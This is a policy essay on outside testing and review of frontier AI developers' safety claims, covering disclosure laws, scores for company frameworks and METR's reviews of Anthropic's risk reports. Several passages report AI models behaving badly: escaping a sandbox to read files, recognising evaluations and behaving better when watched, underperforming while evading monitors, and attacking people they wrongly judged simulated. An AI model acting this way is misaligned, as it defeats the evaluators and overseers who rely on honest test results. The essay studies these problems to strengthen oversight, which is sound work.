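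A transparency report with this much detail about the tester, the task, the number of runs, the access and the result would satisfy the requirement to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" on any reasonable reading. Anthropic published those facts without revealing how to build the model or attack a network. But it did so in October, months after releasing the model, and it had a strong reason to explain itself. Companies have less reason to go into detail about a test that went smoothly.

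The sentence about METR in the Mythos 5 card is closer to what the law seems to call for. It names the evaluator, the risk and the broad result, but by itself it doesn't give the number of days, the version tested or the depth of access. It would probably still be enough in California.

In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports that a "partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. It deserves credit for reporting an unflattering result, but because it doesn't name the partner, readers can't ask whether the partner agrees with the rating.

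Google has disclosed less. Mowshowitz complained that it hadn't named the outside institutions that tested Gemini 3. He hoped they were reputable but saw no way to verify it. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of companies' safety documents, reports that Google's case for Gemini 3 Pro's safety is spread over a model card, a safety report and a methodology supplement. The main safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, came out in November 2025, about two months before California's law took effect.

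That law requires so little that a card with unnamed testers would probably satisfy it today, as long as the description was accurate. A strict prosecutor could argue that "extent" means an amount, so a company must disclose at least the number of tests or days. Google could reply that it had identified which parts of the assessment involved outsiders, and that the law doesn't require names.

Google's general policy on involving outsiders is equally open-ended. Google DeepMind promises on its *Frontier safety* page to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". In a submission to the OECD, Google wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a dangerous capability. Statements like these are probably enough for a framework under California law, but not by themselves under New York law.

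Google has published better information before, in its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The report disclosed that Google had paid the outside groups for their time and that the groups had designed their own methods. Some groups worked on the tests full-time, while others spent one to three days a week on them. These details answer the questions about payment and effort that SB 53 leaves open, without revealing anything that would help a competitor or an attacker.

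### Scores for companies' frameworks

A system card records what outsiders did with one model, while a framework is supposed to commit the company for future models. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had made the Seoul pledge. They tried to measure how much the companies commit to in these frameworks. They left out system cards, partly because a card may describe something the company did once and never promised to repeat.

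The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard), which produced 780 scores. Vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. The overall score is a weighted average across four areas, one of which, governance, includes auditing and transparency to outsiders.

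| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. No single company came close, and seven of the twelve scored zero even on internal audit. But together the companies had already promised most of what the researchers wanted, so a lack of known methods can't explain all the low scores. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is easier to improve than risk analysis because other industries have already worked out how to do it.

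The governance score is only a rough guide to outside involvement. It also covers boards, company culture and who makes decisions, so a company could raise it without involving outsiders. The study also gives full marks on some criteria to a company that relies on outside evaluators in place of strong internal tests, whereas the EU Code requires both.

Companies earn points for what they promise, regardless of its quality. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well on third-party auditing by committing to an auditor that lacked expertise or independence. A company with good private arrangements but a short framework would score badly. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it led them to score G42 generously.

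Some of the scores are already out of date. The researchers judged Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. They did not score a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" that Anthropic published in December 2025, because the May policy was more comprehensive. Judging by its name, the framework may be more relevant to the state laws.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) goes through the tests that each company reported and notes where outsiders carried them out. One entry on hacking lists the developer's own challenges and five practice scenarios, and separately credits an outside assessor, Pattern Labs, with tests of evasion, simulated network attacks, and finding and exploiting flaws. This is closer to what a reader of a transparency report needs, because it separates the outsider's work from the company's.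 But the paper relies on the companies' own documents, so it can't include anything they left out.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* finds that companies have become more explicit about external evaluations. Its examples are the documents for Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Muse Spark. Meta has refused to sign the EU Code, so some disclosure seems to happen without it.

### When a model suspects a test

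Even a long, well-described outside test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the wider research, which draws on tests of unreleased models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

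The 96% figure comes from a single test and doesn't measure the share of runs in which the model changed its behaviour. A model's reasoning can raise the possibility that it is in a test and conclude that this doesn't matter, with no change in what the model does.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic's wording is confusing and that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Without such an estimate, an outside reader can't tell how much to discount a good result.

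A small experiment suggests the discount could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one unusual environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Being told about a test is also different from suspecting one. But if the result holds more widely, evaluators whose tests are recognisable will see a better-behaved model than customers do.

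*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's investigation of the July incident, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

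A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. In the hospital example, a model that refuses to attack a practice network might also refuse to attack a real hospital, or it might have recognised the exercise. If it attacks, the company might argue that the model had recognised that nobody would get hurt, but that is a poor defence after the July incident.

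The problem is greatest for tests of what a model tends to do. Tests of what it can do are less affected, because a model that breaks into a network has still shown that it has the skill, though a model could fail deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being caught. This does not show that Astra does so in ordinary tests.

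OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to stress that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may be aware they are being tested more often than the company believes.

Outside assessors and developers can disagree about what the same good results mean. In their work on the July incident, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Repeating the same test wouldn't settle this disagreement.

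More realistic tests would help, but the July incident shows that they can be dangerous. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and has since tightened its controls. The tighter controls make real harm less likely, but might also make it easier for a model to notice that its surroundings are artificial.

Records of ordinary use avoid some of the problem of models detecting tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use. Most outside evaluators never see those records. As models get better at spotting tests, developers will hold more of the useful evidence, and an evaluator who gets only a copy of the model and four weeks to test it will miss more of that evidence.

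## Outside reviews of a developer's own risk conclusion

Since October 2025, METR has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's conclusions about risk. They are the clearest public examples of outside review, though METR also tests models and often relied on its own test results in these reviews.

### The first review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible, and described the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

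METR agreed with Anthropic's risk conclusion. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. METR listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or explain each one. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

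One of these questions led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make a model's written reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator with access only to the model would have had little chance of discovering this.

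METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, to see whether their answers matched. It had completed only one such interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, but it is weak support for a whole checklist.

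The final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR thought Anthropic was overconfident about what its behaviour tests could rule out, and that the company hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the number fell largely because Anthropic (2025) edited its report in response to the reviews.

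### Right conclusion, weak evidence

The next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that Anthropic shared five passages cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raised two major objections. It thought the model might have recognised some of the behaviour tests, and it found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do unaided, with most of that evidence coming from a small survey of Anthropic staff.

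METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release wouldn't have that evidence.

After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends that readers use the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026). This is sensible, because a reader who saw only the revised report and the milder review would not learn how much METR had to correct.

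METR's third review, published in May, covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated R&D, the danger that AI could take over scientific research and speed up dangerous developments. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Most of its own tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and that survey was central to METR's review.

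The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey's title and wording may also have nudged staff towards answers that made the model look less capable.

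Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed only because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate an important field of research. An auditor might have caught the miscounted answer, but would have had no reason to object to a correctly counted survey whose lowest option was "below 50%".

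METR also published an updated version of this review, which left out the miscount because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. That was somewhat lenient, since Anthropic hadn't yet published the correction, but METR promised a further review if the published changes materially affected its opinion.

### Disagreement over a threshold

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report differed greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

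Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for the section on automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than a complaint about a survey, because companies use thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions.

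Readers can't fully judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

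### Who controlled publication

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Review before publication | Made no changes |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Redaction and veto | Had METR reword one minor issue |
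| May 2026 | Non-public supplement, internal review, survey questions | Redaction and veto | Redacted nothing |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Redacted nothing |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Redacted most of the best evidence in the accompanying assessment |

Anthropic's veto was a weakness, even though the company appears never to have used it. A reviewer that knows its client can suppress a report may soften the report in advance. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no report appeared. METR also said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

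Anthropic has since moved in that direction. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported in October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis. But deeper access also gives METR more information that Anthropic wants to keep secret. In November, METR had more freedom to publish and had to leave out more of its evidence than ever before.

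### Other developers

No other developer appears to have published a series of its own risk conclusions alongside an outsider's reviews of them. The closest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would operate outside human control. It formed its own conclusions instead of reviewing ones the companies had already written. This arguably demands more of an outsider, but it also makes it harder to see where a company's reasoning went wrong. METR also lists Amazon as a partner in its pilot risk assessments.

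### What Anthropic has promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy calls outside review of these reports "an experiment" and requires it in two situations.

The first trigger applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Redactions count as significant if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. Anthropic's leadership decides whether a model meets the first condition, and METR's November review shows that an outsider can read the evidence on a threshold differently. The trigger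 also doesn't cover other dangers, so a heavily redacted conclusion about biological weapons wouldn't require a review if the model fell short on automated research.

The second situation is a request from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not yet requested one.

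When a review is due, the reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and has 30 days to comment publicly. The reviewer must judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds, and whether the redactions are reasonable. It must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic treated it. But the chief executive and another senior official make the final decision on the risk assessment, and they are not required to wait for the review.

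The policy separately commits Anthropic to having a third party review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. This is an auditor's job, and the policy expressly limits the review to procedure.

All of this is voluntary. Anthropic addresses its duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking a promise made only in this policy probably wouldn't count under California law as failing to follow its framework.

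In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. It also said that companies signing the White House accord had pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could presumably keep that pledge without letting an outsider judge its risk conclusion.

### Is METR independent enough?

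In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and has too many ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR could meet the rules that apply to accountants.

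METR runs on donations and discloses conflicts of interest that it can't remove, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company, or with relatives, partners or housemates there, but not those with friends there. METR's record counts in its favour, because it told readers that Anthropic's evidence failed to support the company's conclusion, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority, since METR can criticise a risk estimate but can't make Anthropic change it.

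### How a review can change an estimate

The following example is invented. A developer wants to estimate the yearly chance that criminals use its model to carry out a major attack on a hospital. It assumes 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, which makes an average of 0.1 successes a year. If the attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one success is:

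1 - e^(-attempts × success rate)

Here e is about 2.718, and e^(-attempts × success rate) is the chance of a year with no successful attack. The developer gets about 9.5%.

| Who looks at the estimate | Attempts a year | Success rate | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 0.5% | about 9.5% |
| External evaluator | 20 | 2% | about 33% |
| Auditor | 20 | 2% | about 33% |
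| Outside reviewer | 40 | 2% | about 55% |

The external evaluator tests the model and finds that attempts succeed 2% of the time. The auditor confirms that the developer followed its procedure and changes nothing. The outside reviewer asks where the figure of 20 came from, learns that it includes only attacks hospitals reported to the police, and considers 40 at least as plausible.

The reviewer can be useful without knowing the true number of attempts. Suppose the developer has promised to release the model only if the yearly chance of a successful attempt is below 10%. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the estimate stays below that limit only with five or fewer attempts a year. The reviewer can then ask whether the evidence rules out more than five.

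A review can also lower an estimate. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but criminals share methods, so their attempts may tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and in the other, none can succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 40 attempts succeeds is now about 40%, because all the successes fall in the first case.

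### The case for a legal duty

Testing a model cannot verify the assumed number of attempts. The EU Code requires outside tests but leaves the estimate to the company, and the Illinois audit checks compliance. A developer can therefore satisfy both without anyone outside the company asking why it assumed 20 attempts.

METR's reviews suggest that this problem happens in practice. Anthropic volunteered for outside review and presumably expected its arguments to hold up, yet METR found a miscounted survey, a wrong answer about training and a conclusion that the published evidence didn't support. Developers that never invite reviewers may well have made similar mistakes.

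Some proposals would make such reviews routine, including New York's bill on frontier examiners. The 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "auditing" broadly, to include verifying a developer's safety claims with deep access to non-public information. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. That would go well beyond what METR does now, because an outsider could reject a developer's argument.

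### Objections and replies

One objection is that there is no agreed method for judging a risk estimate. METR's rough method is to consider, for each of a developer's main claims, whether the evidence is clearly presented, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. It calls an issue "significant" if it adds real uncertainty and "critical" if it is likely to affect the main conclusion. But these ratings depend partly on what else the reviewer knows. In the May review, METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. A law would therefore have to specify whether the reviewer judges the developer's argument or the truth of its conclusion. The argument is the better choice for a legal duty, because two reviewers who disagree on whether 20 or 40 attempts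 is right could probably still agree that the developer had given no good reason for 20.

Expertise is also scarce. METR didn't look deeply into whether AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It began the May review on 6 March and published it about two months later. Splitting a report among specialists, which Anthropic's policy allows, would help, and so would reviewing periodic reports instead of every release. AI could also do some of the reading. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August report, but Claude is not independent of Anthropic. Even with these changes, requiring reviews for every large developer at once would probably produce some poor ones, so it would make sense to begin with the few companies that have the most capable models.

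Outside review can also blur responsibility. If a reviewer endorses an estimate and the attack happens anyway, the developer can point to the endorsement. The reviewer may also become a co-author, since METR recommends changes, Anthropic makes some of them, and METR then reviews the revised report. Publishing the review of the original version, as METR does, at least shows who contributed what. A law could also leave the developer to decide whether to accept the risk, and require it to answer each serious objection in writing. The developer would then find it harder to blame the reviewer, particularly if it had gone ahead against the reviewer's advice.

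Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer. A reviewer needs the information that a competitor or criminal would most like to have, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. METR limits this risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such measures can protect the developer's secrets, but they don't help readers check the reviewer's reasoning. A reviewer can still tell the public whether the developer's redactions are reasonable. In March, METR judged that all five of Anthropic's redactions protected the company without hiding much that mattered to the public, although it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage.

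That assurance is weaker when the company removes most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in November. A regulator could receive the unredacted review, much as the AI Office already receives the Model Report, and question the reviewer and the developer about where they differ. The public would still have to trust someone, but that could be an official who sees both sides' evidence and doesn't need the developer's permission to see the next report.
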